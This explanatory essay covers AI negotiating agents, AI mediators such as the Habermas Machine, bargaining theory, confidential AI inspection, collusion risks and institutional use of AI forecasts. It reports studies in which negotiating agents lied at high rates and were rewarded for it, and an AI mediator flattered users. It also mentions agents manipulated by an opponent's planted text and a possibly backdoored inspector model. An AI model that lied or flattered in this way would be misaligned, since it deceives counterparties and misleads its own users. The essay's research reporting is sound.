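The largest study of how negotiating agents behave is a competition that MIT researchers ran online in February 2025. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The three scenarios were the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). The researchers examined how the agents' warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance related to their results.

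Warm agents reached more deals and tended to create and claim more value. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value when they reached a deal, but they ended more negotiations without one. In a hypothetical example, an agent that takes 70% of the surplus but reaches a deal in only 60% of its negotiations averages 42% of the surplus, less than the 45% averaged by an agent that takes 50% and reaches a deal in 90%.

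MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two AI negotiating agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away so often that it also did badly at claiming value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It reached deals, created value and claimed value for itself.

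These results don't show that the ministry would get a better deal by adding friendly phrases to its agent's prompt. The entrants chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. Therapist 2.0 combined warmth with a firm instruction to claim value, so its results can't show how much the warmth contributed. The large number of negotiations doesn't solve this problem, because they all came from a much smaller number of prompts.

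The wording of the conversations is even harder to interpret. The researchers found that expressions of gratitude were associated with reaching a deal, and long conversations with failing to reach one. But a negotiator has more to be grateful for when talks are going well, and talks may drag on because the two sides are far apart.

A better test would pair each prompt with a copy that differed only in its instructions about warmth, and have both play the same opponents. Even then, the result could depend on the opponents. Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. A ministry facing an outbreak with only one possible supplier would be in that position.

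Agents can also be manipulated by text that an opponent writes, which is a reason not to give them secrets they don't need.

### Agents against trained negotiators

The MIT agents negotiated only with each other. PieArena also tested an agent against people, using exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school. Students bargained with GPT-5 by typed messages for up to six rounds, and neither side knew the other's payoffs.

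In one exercise, GPT-5 and a student negotiated the price of a property, so one side's gain was the other's loss. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average in the 68 sessions of the main analysis. But it was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role.

In the other exercise, a job offer negotiation with several issues to trade, Zhu, Cui and colleagues assigned the roles at random. The students, who had just had extra coaching on this kind of negotiation, took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but with only 40 sessions in the analysis, the test doesn't show that the students and GPT-5 were equally good.

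The researchers also measured how much joint surplus two negotiators of the same kind could create in a similar job exercise. They tried each model alone and with a scaffold that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

| Pair | Share of highest possible joint surplus | Share with scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two students | 87.4% | – |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
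| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The scaffold made a large difference to the weaker pairs and hardly any to GPT-5. However, when Zhu, Cui and colleagues added it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of correct calculations in exercises with several issues fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, perhaps because the model had more text to keep track of.

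All the students came from one school, though the researchers cite earlier work that found trained students negotiate about as well as professionals. PieArena also tested AI only as a delegate, so it doesn't show whether a student would have done better with GPT-5 as an adviser or coach.

### When one side has the better agent

If a negotiation is only about price, a better agent can only make its user money by taking it from the other side. Suppose a sale creates a surplus of 100, which two people without agents would split equally. A good agent costs 2 and gets its user 60 against someone without one, roughly GPT-5's share against the students. If only one side buys an agent, the buyer of the agent ends up with 58 and the other side with 40. If both buy one, they end up with 48 each. Each side is better off buying an agent whatever the other does, but when both do, each has less than the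 50 they would have had without agents.

When a negotiation covers several issues, two good agents can leave both sides better off. In the vaccine purchase, for example, they might find that the two sides can trade early delivery for advance payment.

But if only the manufacturer has a good agent, the joint surplus can rise while the ministry loses. Suppose the agent gets the ministry to pay everything in advance and offers delivery after 54 days, six days earlier than in the halfway deal. On the same scale, this deal is worth 36 points to the ministry and 68 to the manufacturer. The joint surplus rises from 25 in the halfway deal to 49, but the ministry is 4 points worse off. Researchers who reported only joint surplus would count this as a success.

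In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulated haggling, stronger models generally got better prices for their users, but the seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer changed it by up to 14.9 points. This may be because only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, so it had more private information to use well or badly. If the same pattern holds in real shops, consumers couldn't protect themselves from a retailer's strong agent just by paying for a better agent.

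A less capable model can earn its user a higher profit. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain negotiations with OpenAI models. The buyer's expected profit was $2,782 with GPT-4o-mini and $2,059 with the much more capable GPT-5.2, which tended to produce more balanced deals. The $2,782 figure accounts for GPT-4o-mini failing to reach a deal 15.4% of the time and making irrational deals 11.8% of the time. A retailer making thousands of small purchases might accept those failures for a higher average profit, but a ministry making a single purchase of vaccine before a possible outbreak probably shouldn't.

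Giving both sides the same agent removes one source of inequality but doesn't guarantee a good deal. Without a scaffold, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created less joint surplus than two students did. The manufacturer may still know more or have better alternatives. The parties could instead share a neutral AI mediator, but that has its own problems.

### Evidence from real deals

Independent evidence from real negotiations is scarce. MIT Sloan says Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, but gives no figures for what they saved or how their suppliers fared.

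Project Deal used real goods and real money, but the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the models and ran the trial among its own staff. Each of the 69 employees had a budget of $100, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Colleagues trading small items have little reason to bluff or hide what they want, so the trial shows that agents can complete such deals, but it offers less evidence of how they would handle a vaccine contract.

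Some employees' agents used Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, and others used the smaller Haiku. The Opus agents closed about two more deals on average. That is a noticeable gap, since the 69 people made 186 deals, or about five each, but it doesn't show that the extra deals were good ones. VPN Central also raises the concern that people with weaker agents may get worse terms and still feel the deal was fair. If so, satisfaction surveys would not reveal the harm, and people would have no reason to look for a better agent.

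### Who answers for a delegate's promises

A delegate can commit the ministry to something that no official has agreed to. Suppose the delegate promises payment within ten days when the treasury needs thirty, and the manufacturer turns away another buyer because of that promise. The software can't pay compensation, so the ministry, the manufacturer or the developer has to bear the cost. Zhu, Thain and colleagues call the uncertainty about who is to blame an "accountability vacuum", and argue that it keeps organisations from delegating important negotiations.

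There is a good case for holding the ministry to the promise. The ministry chose to delegate and could have limited what its agent could offer. If it could disown the promise as a software error, it could keep the commitments that turned out well and cancel the rest. Manufacturers would soon learn to ignore the agent's offers, which would make it useless as a negotiator. The case is weaker if the offer was so strange that the manufacturer must have known it was a mistake. The developer should bear more of the cost if it assured the ministry that the agent could never exceed its limits.

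Delegates may also lie. In PieArena's simulated negotiations between agents, the lie rate was about 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when agents negotiated only a price than when they negotiated several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50% in the first case and 23% in the second. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that bluffing about costs or rival quotes is easier because such claims are hard to check. Other language models judged what counted as a lie, and the researchers checked their judgements against people's. Agents that lied more than their opponents also took a slightly larger share of the surplus, so a developer who trains an agent only to get good prices may end up rewarding lies.

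The ministry's delegate might claim that another supplier has quoted a lower price when none has. Even if the official never asked it to bluff, the manufacturer will blame the ministry if it finds out. The ministry can keep full transcripts and have a program check the delegate's factual claims against the documents it was given.

The ministry can also announce beforehand that no deal is binding until a named official signs it. This protects the ministry from unauthorised promises if the official reads the terms before signing. But if she regularly rewrites them, the delegate has become an adviser, and the manufacturer has little reason to make it its best offer.

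## AI mediators and agreements between parties who distrust each other

The ministry and the manufacturer could share an AI mediator, which helps both sides reach a deal but can't impose one. If the official tells the manufacturer that early delivery matters three times as much to her as the payment terms, the manufacturer may charge more for speed. She can instead tell the mediator in confidence, and the manufacturer can do the same about how badly it needs cash. The mediator can then propose early delivery in return for advance payment, without revealing where the idea came from.

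A mediator can also limit what the parties reveal when a proposal fails. It can ask each side privately whether it would accept a package, and announce the result only if both say yes. If no deal is announced, a side that said yes can tell that the other refused, but a side that said no doesn't learn the other's answer.

AI mediation works only if the software keeps each side's confidential information from the other. A language model given both sides' negotiating limits in the same conversation might reveal one. It would be safer to give each side a separate conversation and have ordinary code pass only approved proposals between them. The two sides could also test the mediator for bias by running invented disputes through it twice, with the roles swapped the second time.

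In a joint conversation, the mediator must decide when to speak. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a language model write its own rules for this from recorded three-person conversations. They then used the rules in 462 live conversations, a third of which were negotiations over real money. The facilitator following these rules spoke about 25% less often than earlier AI facilitators with hand-written instructions, and participants reported less friction. However, the two sets of conversations involved different people at different times, without random assignment, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

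### A dispute over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared an AI mediator with untrained human mediators and with no mediator. They recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. The buyer and seller had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

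After each message, a small model rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed an intervention. Any rating above 7 prompted a larger model, GPT-5, to write one. The AI might suggest that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and that both then post neutral reviews. It suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The human mediators tended to say that both sides would have to compromise.

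Another language model scored the emotion in the sellers' messages from 0 to 1. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI's interventions to 0.18 after them, and did not change significantly with a human mediator. Mediators tend to step in when people are angriest, so some of the fall could have happened anyway. To check this, Hale and Gratch marked the moments in the unmediated disputes when the AI would have intervened, and found no significant fall after those moments. The emotion scores are a weaker point, because they correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03), and both count as negative emotion.

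| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

The differences in the table could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI's advantage over human mediators seemed to grow when the two sides had more to gain from a trade, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch scored disputes without a deal as zero points, so a higher average could reflect better deals, more deals, or both.

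The mediators in the experiment could also see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, which gave them an unusual advantage. In the vaccine purchase, the mediator would have to learn each side's priorities from people who might have reasons to mislead it.

### Preparing each side separately

Human mediators often talk to each side alone before the first joint meeting, but many skip this step. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversations beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. The paper's system holds these conversations. One language model talks to the party, a second estimates the party's priorities and mood, a third checks each message before it goes out, and a fourth writes a summary for the human mediator. Each party talks to a separate copy of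 the system, so it can't look for trades between the parties.

Bergen and Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two imaginary roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts on a five-point scale, from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. The AI's estimates of the students' preferences had a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. Neither mediator made students feel significantly better prepared to understand the roommates' point of view.

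The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what the students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate of 18.9%. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward (up 0.20), while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important (down 0.36). If the official's mediator praised every demand she made, she might arrive at the joint meeting less willing to trade.

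Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask what would happen if the roommates disagreed. They also made the checking model stricter. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust rose less than before, and the rise was no longer significant, so some of the earlier trust may have come from the flattery. They don't report whether the changes made students more flexible. Students didn't go on to negotiate in either study, so the evidence covers only how prepared they felt, not what deals they would reach.

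### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, looks for statements that a divided group can endorse, without the participants talking to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

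About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The program then counts the predicted rankings as votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, calls this step a simulated election.

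Suppose five citizens discuss when the ministry should buy vaccine, and the second model predicts these rankings of three drafts:

| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Buy now | Reserve doses | Wait |
| Two | Wait | Reserve doses | Buy now |
| One | Reserve doses | Buy now | Wait |

The "reserve doses" draft wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, even though only one citizen ranks it first. The machine's voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

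The real participants then rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, where one member of each group acted as the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the opinions.

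The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by the gap between the percentages of members on each side, which is 60 points for a four-to-one split. The gap grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share with unanimous views rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the private process may matter more than whether an AI runs it.

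Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The machine gave their views a proportionate weight of 0.29 in its first statements, and a larger weight of 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, people's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results. Its members' views shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, for example, but views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a mistake that most members share could appear in the group's statement.

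### What an endorsed statement proves

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that participants' rankings show that they found a statement acceptable, but not that they reasoned their way to common ground. The machine might have produced wording vague enough for everyone to accept. He recommends measuring whether people come to share an understanding of how their reasons lead to their preferences, which they can do while still disagreeing. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They suggest that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement, which can still give them a basis for later proposals.

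Other critics question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation, which is hard when participants never meet.

For negotiators, a bigger limitation is that people can endorse a statement without committing to anything. A citizen who agrees that the country should reserve doses doesn't have to pay for them or give up anything in return. People also have more reason to manipulate a mediator when money depends on the result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that participants can skew the consensus statements ordinary language models write by planting text in the opinions they submit. Its defences substantially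 reduced the problem, but better detectors may also lead to more sophisticated attacks.

Researchers have since mostly tried to include more people. The follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten. The machine would find a statement for each group, then combine the statements ten at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but the method still needs testing on real groups.

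Participants still have to read and write, so *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for them. In Flechtner's own experiments, which covered 1,980 test runs, groups of five language models began with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Agreement among such similar representatives might be weak evidence of what the people they represent would accept. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans that found respondents less willing to join deliberation run by AI.

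### Why rational parties fail to agree

Better wording and calmer conversation help when people have misunderstood each other, but bargaining can also fail when both sides are calm and understand the situation well. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates the puzzle with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each of them 10. Strongland then expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and Weakville expects 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

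Fearon's first explanation is private information that a country has a motive to misstate. Suppose Weakville has secret defences that raise its chance of winning to 50%. It now expects 40 from fighting, while Strongland still expects 70, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. If Strongland knew the truth, it would expect only 40 and they could agree. But Weakville would claim to have secret defences even if it had none, so Strongland has no reason to believe it. Weakville could prove its claim by showing the defences, but that might help Strongland defeat them. An AI that could confirm that the defences exist without revealing how they work would remove this obstacle.

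The second explanation is that a country may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose Weakville is building a weapon that will raise its chance of winning from 20% to 60% next year. It offers to accept 20 now and never ask for more. But next year it could expect 50 from fighting, so it would probably demand at least that much. That would leave Strongland with 50 or less, whereas it can expect 70 by attacking now. Even if Weakville means to keep its promise, Strongland can't rely on a future Weakville government to do so.

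AI can help with commitment mainly by making breaches easier to detect. The two countries could agree that Weakville will stop building the weapon, provided that Strongland can verify this. If Weakville would gain 10 from an undetected breach and lose 30 from a detected one, it gains on average from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 25%. A monitoring system that raised the chance from 10% to 40% would make compliance the better choice. But some country or institution must be able and willing to impose the loss for a detected breach. The ministry and the manufacturer have courts for this, while rival states often have nothing equivalent.

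Scholars often add a third cause, stakes that the parties can't divide, although Fearon writes that there are essentially just two. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, lists shared control and side-payments as ways around this problem. If two ministries need the same batch of vaccine and half a batch is no use to either, one could take the whole batch and pay the other or promise them the next one. An AI can search through many such deals, but it can't help much if a people would accept no payment for a holy site.

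### Why a discreet mediator is not enough

Private information limits even a perfect mediator. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for one seller and one buyer of a single item. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Each side privately knows what the item is worth to it. The other side knows only the range of possible values and how likely they are.
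- The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile.
- Each side tries to maximise its expected gain in money and can refuse to take part.
- Nobody outside the bargain adds money to it.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the two sides trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, no matter how capable the mediator is.

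Suppose the manufacturer has a spare cold-storage unit. Its value to the ministry and its cost to the manufacturer are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 million. If the two sides traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, their average joint gain would be 1/6 of a million.

A ministry that values the unit at 0.8 could claim 0.7 to get a lower price, so the procedure must leave it enough profit that it gains nothing by lying. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, a ministry with value v would trade with probability v, because that is the chance that the manufacturer's cost is lower. Each small increase in its value must therefore raise its expected profit by v times that increase. Adding up these increases from a value of 0 gives a required profit of v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer also needs an average of 1/6. Together they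 need an average of 1/3, but trade creates an average gain of only 1/6.

Under the best possible procedure, therefore, the two sides trade only when the ministry's value exceeds the manufacturer's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, which is about 84% of the full 1/6 and exactly enough to reward both sides for honesty. The procedure misses the 44% of worthwhile trades that offer the smallest gains.

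A mediator could achieve this result by collecting one sealed offer from each side. If the ministry's offer is at least as high as the manufacturer's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. But the ministry has a reason to offer less than the unit is worth to it, and the manufacturer has a reason to ask for more than its cost. In one stable pair of strategies, the ministry offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the manufacturer asks 2c/3 + 1/4, where v is the unit's value to the ministry and c is the manufacturer's cost. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the ministry offers 0.48 and the manufacturer asks 0.52, so they don't trade and they lose a joint gain of 0.2.

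A mediator that only keeps secrets can't avoid this loss, because secrecy doesn't stop a party from lying to get a better price. The theorem already covers procedures in which each side reports to a perfectly discreet mediator. An AI mediator may still help people get closer to 84% than they would by themselves, which would be valuable if they usually do much worse.

A mediator that can verify private facts changes the theorem's first assumption. If it could confirm both the ministry's value and the manufacturer's cost, it could set a price halfway between them whenever a trade was worthwhile. Verifying the cost alone would also secure every worthwhile trade, because the mediator could offer the unit at cost and the ministry would buy it whenever its value was higher. But the ministry would then get the whole gain, so the manufacturer would have little reason to let the mediator verify its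 cost unless the ministry paid it something beforehand.

Costs are easier to verify than how much a party values something. The manufacturer can document its costs with invoices and contracts, but the value of cold storage to the ministry depends on the ministry's judgement about future outbreaks.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every bargain. If both sides know that the vaccine is worth at least 10 million to the ministry and costs the manufacturer at most 6 million, they can trade at a fixed price of 8 million without revealing anything more. They may still fail to agree because each holds out for a better price, and a mediator could help by proposing a fair price.

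### Inspection without disclosure

Suppose a manufacturer promises a ministry that no other customer pays less. To check this, someone has to read the manufacturer's other contracts, which are confidential. A human auditor could do it, but would remember their contents. In principle, an AI inspector could read every contract on a sealed computer, report only whether any price was lower, and then be erased along with its notes. States could use the same method to check compliance with a treaty without revealing military or industrial secrets to their rivals.

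Arms-control researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. They designed "information barriers", devices that measure a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only a red or green light. A language model could check much more varied evidence, such as emails, laboratory notes and shipping records, but it would be much harder to verify than a simple measuring device.

Both sides would first have to agree on the model and examine it for hidden behaviour. A manufacturer that supplied the model might have trained it to overlook certain contracts, and current methods can't reliably rule this out. The two sides would then need proof that the sealed computer was running that exact model, which requires hardware that neither could secretly alter.

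The inspector also needs complete and authentic records. If the manufacturer leaves out the one contract with a lower price, the AI can honestly report that it found no breach. It could compare the contracts with bank payments and shipments, but somebody has to check that those records are complete too. A state can similarly hide an entire site, so treaty inspectors would probably still need satellites, physical visits and informants.

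Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets. The ministry could ask ten times whether the manufacturer's cost is above some figure, choosing a new figure each time to halve the remaining range, and so narrow the cost to less than a thousandth of the original range. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the inspector answers them.

False alarms are harder to deal with when nobody can see the evidence. Suppose the inspector catches 90% of breaches but also wrongly reports a breach in 5% of honest cases, and one party in 20 cheats. In 1,000 inspections it would catch 45 of the 50 cheats and falsely accuse about 48 of the 950 honest parties, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong. An accused party might have to clear its name by revealing the secrets the inspection was meant to protect. The parties could agree beforehand that an alarm leads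 to a limited inspection by people from a neutral country.

AI inspection of this kind remains a proposal because it needs all these safeguards at once, and states would have to trust them to protect secrets when a leak could not be undone. A commercial trial would be a sensible start, since a leaked price list does less damage than a leaked weapon design. The ministry and the manufacturer could also plant known breaches in the records and see how many the inspector finds.

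### When agreement harms everyone else

Tools that help distrustful parties cooperate can also help them collude. Suppose two vaccine manufacturers secretly agree to charge a health ministry high prices. Each can earn more for a while by undercutting the other, and this temptation helps protect the ministry. An AI that verified both firms' prices would weaken that protection.

Suppose each firm earns 10 million a year while both keep prices high. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns at a rate of 16 million a year until the other notices, and then both earn 4 million a year. If the other takes a year to notice, cheating brings in 16 + 4 = 20 million over two years, the same as keeping to the agreement. If an AI detects the lower price within a month, the cheating firm gains 0.5 million in the first month and loses 0.5 million in each of the next 23. Cheating now loses money, so the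 cartel is more stable and the ministry keeps overpaying.

Measuring a mediator's success by joint surplus could hide the harm, because joint surplus counts only the negotiating parties' gains, so the cartel's agreement would score well. Confidential inspection might also leave competition authorities with less evidence than emails between executives would.

One response is to limit what the tools may be used for. A provider could refuse to mediate between competing sellers over prices, keep sealed records that a court can open, and publish the fact that an agreement exists even when its details are secret. When an agreement would affect many other people, they or their representatives could take part in the talks. However, a mediator whose records a court can open is less attractive to honest parties with secrets, and some useful agreements between competitors, such as those to share safety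 data, might need special permission.

The rules would also do little against firms that run their own models. Competition authorities would still have to look for suspicious prices, as they do now, and could use AI to do so. Cartels have long monitored their members without AI, so the added danger depends on how much cheaper and more reliable AI makes that monitoring. The benefit to honest parties depends on the same improvement, so it is hard to get the benefit without the danger.

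## Whether institutions decide better with AI support

An AI tool can regularly improve a ministry's decisions only if five conditions hold. Some high-stakes decisions must fail because of poor judgement, rather than bad luck or conflicting goals among the people involved. The tool must be able to correct those errors of judgement. Its output must reach the person who decides while the choice is still open, and that person must act on it. The institution's incentives, such as officials' fear of blame, must not undo the improvement.

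A low success rate at any step between spotting an error and correcting the final decision limits how much an AI tool can help. Suppose a ministry makes 100 costly decisions, and 15 contain an avoidable error of judgement. The tool spots half of these errors, its output arrives in time in 60% of those cases, the official acts on it in half of those, and 80% of her changes survive the rest of the process. The tool then improves 15 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.8 decisions. With the other rates unchanged, a tool that spotted every error would improve only 3.6.

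Forecasting tournaments test only whether a tool can correct errors. The best evidence on the other conditions comes from the US intelligence agencies, which collected forecasts from thousands of people for a decade but hardly used them.

### Accurate forecasts that few people used

In 2003 Congress stopped DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, from opening a website where anyone with a credit card could bet on assassinations, coups and terrorist attacks. Lawmakers worried that terrorists could profit from their own attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012).

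The intelligence agencies opened a prediction market in 2010 on a classified network, using points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there. One official they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market.

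The tournament that the Good Judgment Project won had even less effect on reports. Its pooled forecasts were more accurate than the market's, and the agencies circulated the project's training module among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use such forecasts in a finished report. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* quotes the programme's aim to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts", which did not include getting officials to use them.

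The market lapsed because no office took lasting responsibility for it. The National Intelligence Council ran it and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run an established system. Funding ended in 2020.

*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) disputes the main comparison between the market and ordinary intelligence reports. In that comparison, five analysts who had not worked on the reports gave their own forecasts and then estimated the probability each report implied. An analyst who misread a report could have made it look less accurate than it was. If the market was in fact more accurate, the reports contained errors that a better method could have corrected.

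Even if the market's estimates were clearly better, that would not show that poor estimates had caused poor decisions. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. She is right about any choice where the probability needed to justify acting is below 20% or above 40%, but the interviews can't show how common such choices are.

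A ministry could use its own files to test whether poor judgement explains why some of its decisions turned out badly. It could take the papers from 50 old decisions, half of which turned out badly, remove all information about the outcomes, and ask reviewers which decisions contained an avoidable error. If the reviewers found such errors just as often in the decisions that turned out well, poor judgement would probably not explain much of the difference in outcomes.

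### Why officials ignored the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56%, and doubt or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy in 48%. Difficulty of use and lack of transparency each came up in 8%.

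Some of the individual answers are more informative than the percentages. One interviewee thought mid-level officials might fear a record of their errors. Another said the market threatened the hierarchy because it gave everyone's view the same weight. A third said he hadn't used forecasting platforms as an analyst because he hadn't known they were valuable and had thought they were for bored colleagues without a real job.

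The percentages are only a rough guide to what went wrong. All the interviewees already knew about these programmes, and asking about making programmes permanent tends to prompt answers about budgets and bosses. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd's forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of the method, so the 8% figure may understate how much transparency matters.

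Many interviewees thought a senior "champion" could solve much of the problem. For example, if the president's daily briefing included these forecasts, analysts would have a reason to supply them. One interviewee said a few stories of forecasts changing a leader's decision would do more for adoption than any rigorous study of accuracy. He may be right, but an inaccurate tool can also produce such stories by luck.

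AI removes some of these obstacles. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. The paper also argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change its probability. An AI forecaster can answer such questions before a meeting starts, while a prediction market supplies only a number. These advantages don't, however, give an office a reason to take responsibility for the system.

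### What current users measure

Outsiders know little about the effects of these tools, as the example of Mantic shows. Mantic is the London start-up whose bot came second in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. In August 2025 it claimed that its predictions would transform decision-making in business and policy (Tech.eu, *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*, 2025). According to Hürriyet Daily News, it has since worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation of that company's industry might develop.

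An investor on Mantic's board says that some companies and government agencies have built its AI into their work. But Mantic declined to name its customers, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). These accounts report that customers use the forecasts, but not whether anyone measured the customers' decisions or the results.

Early in the tournament, Mantic gave the eventual winner of Colombia's presidential election about a 40% chance, while the consensus was about 30%. Mantic's forecast was better, but a company with business in Colombia would have gained from it only if the company would prepare for his victory at a 40% chance but not at 30%.

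Hedge funds and trading firms are among the most eager customers for AI forecasts. They can at least compare their profits with and without the forecasts, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Some public bodies publish figures for their AI tools, but not on the quality of decisions. Caddy is an assistant that helps staff at the charity Citizens Advice find guidance while they answer the public. Kurrant's *Britain bets big on AI transformation with tech giants Meta and Anthropic* reports that a test on about 1,000 calls suggested Caddy could halve response times. In the same test, 80% of its answers needed no revision and staff felt twice as confident. The Cabinet Office has adopted it to help staff find guidance on awarding grants. The test results don't show whether the answers were right, because an adviser who trusts a wrong answer can also respond quickly, feel confident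 and make no revisions.

The Week's *Palantir’s growing influence on the British state* reports that the number of health service organisations using a data platform from the American company Palantir rose from 118 to 151, against a target of 240. These figures measure adoption, so they don't show whether the platform improves the organisations' decisions.

Other uses are too new to have results. The UK government's *UK launches new AI partnership to boost climate security* announces that the Foreign Office is supporting a partnership on AI weather forecasting, which will start in the Philippines. The partnership would be a good subject for a study of outcomes, because researchers could record who received a storm warning, what they did and what they lost.

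### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

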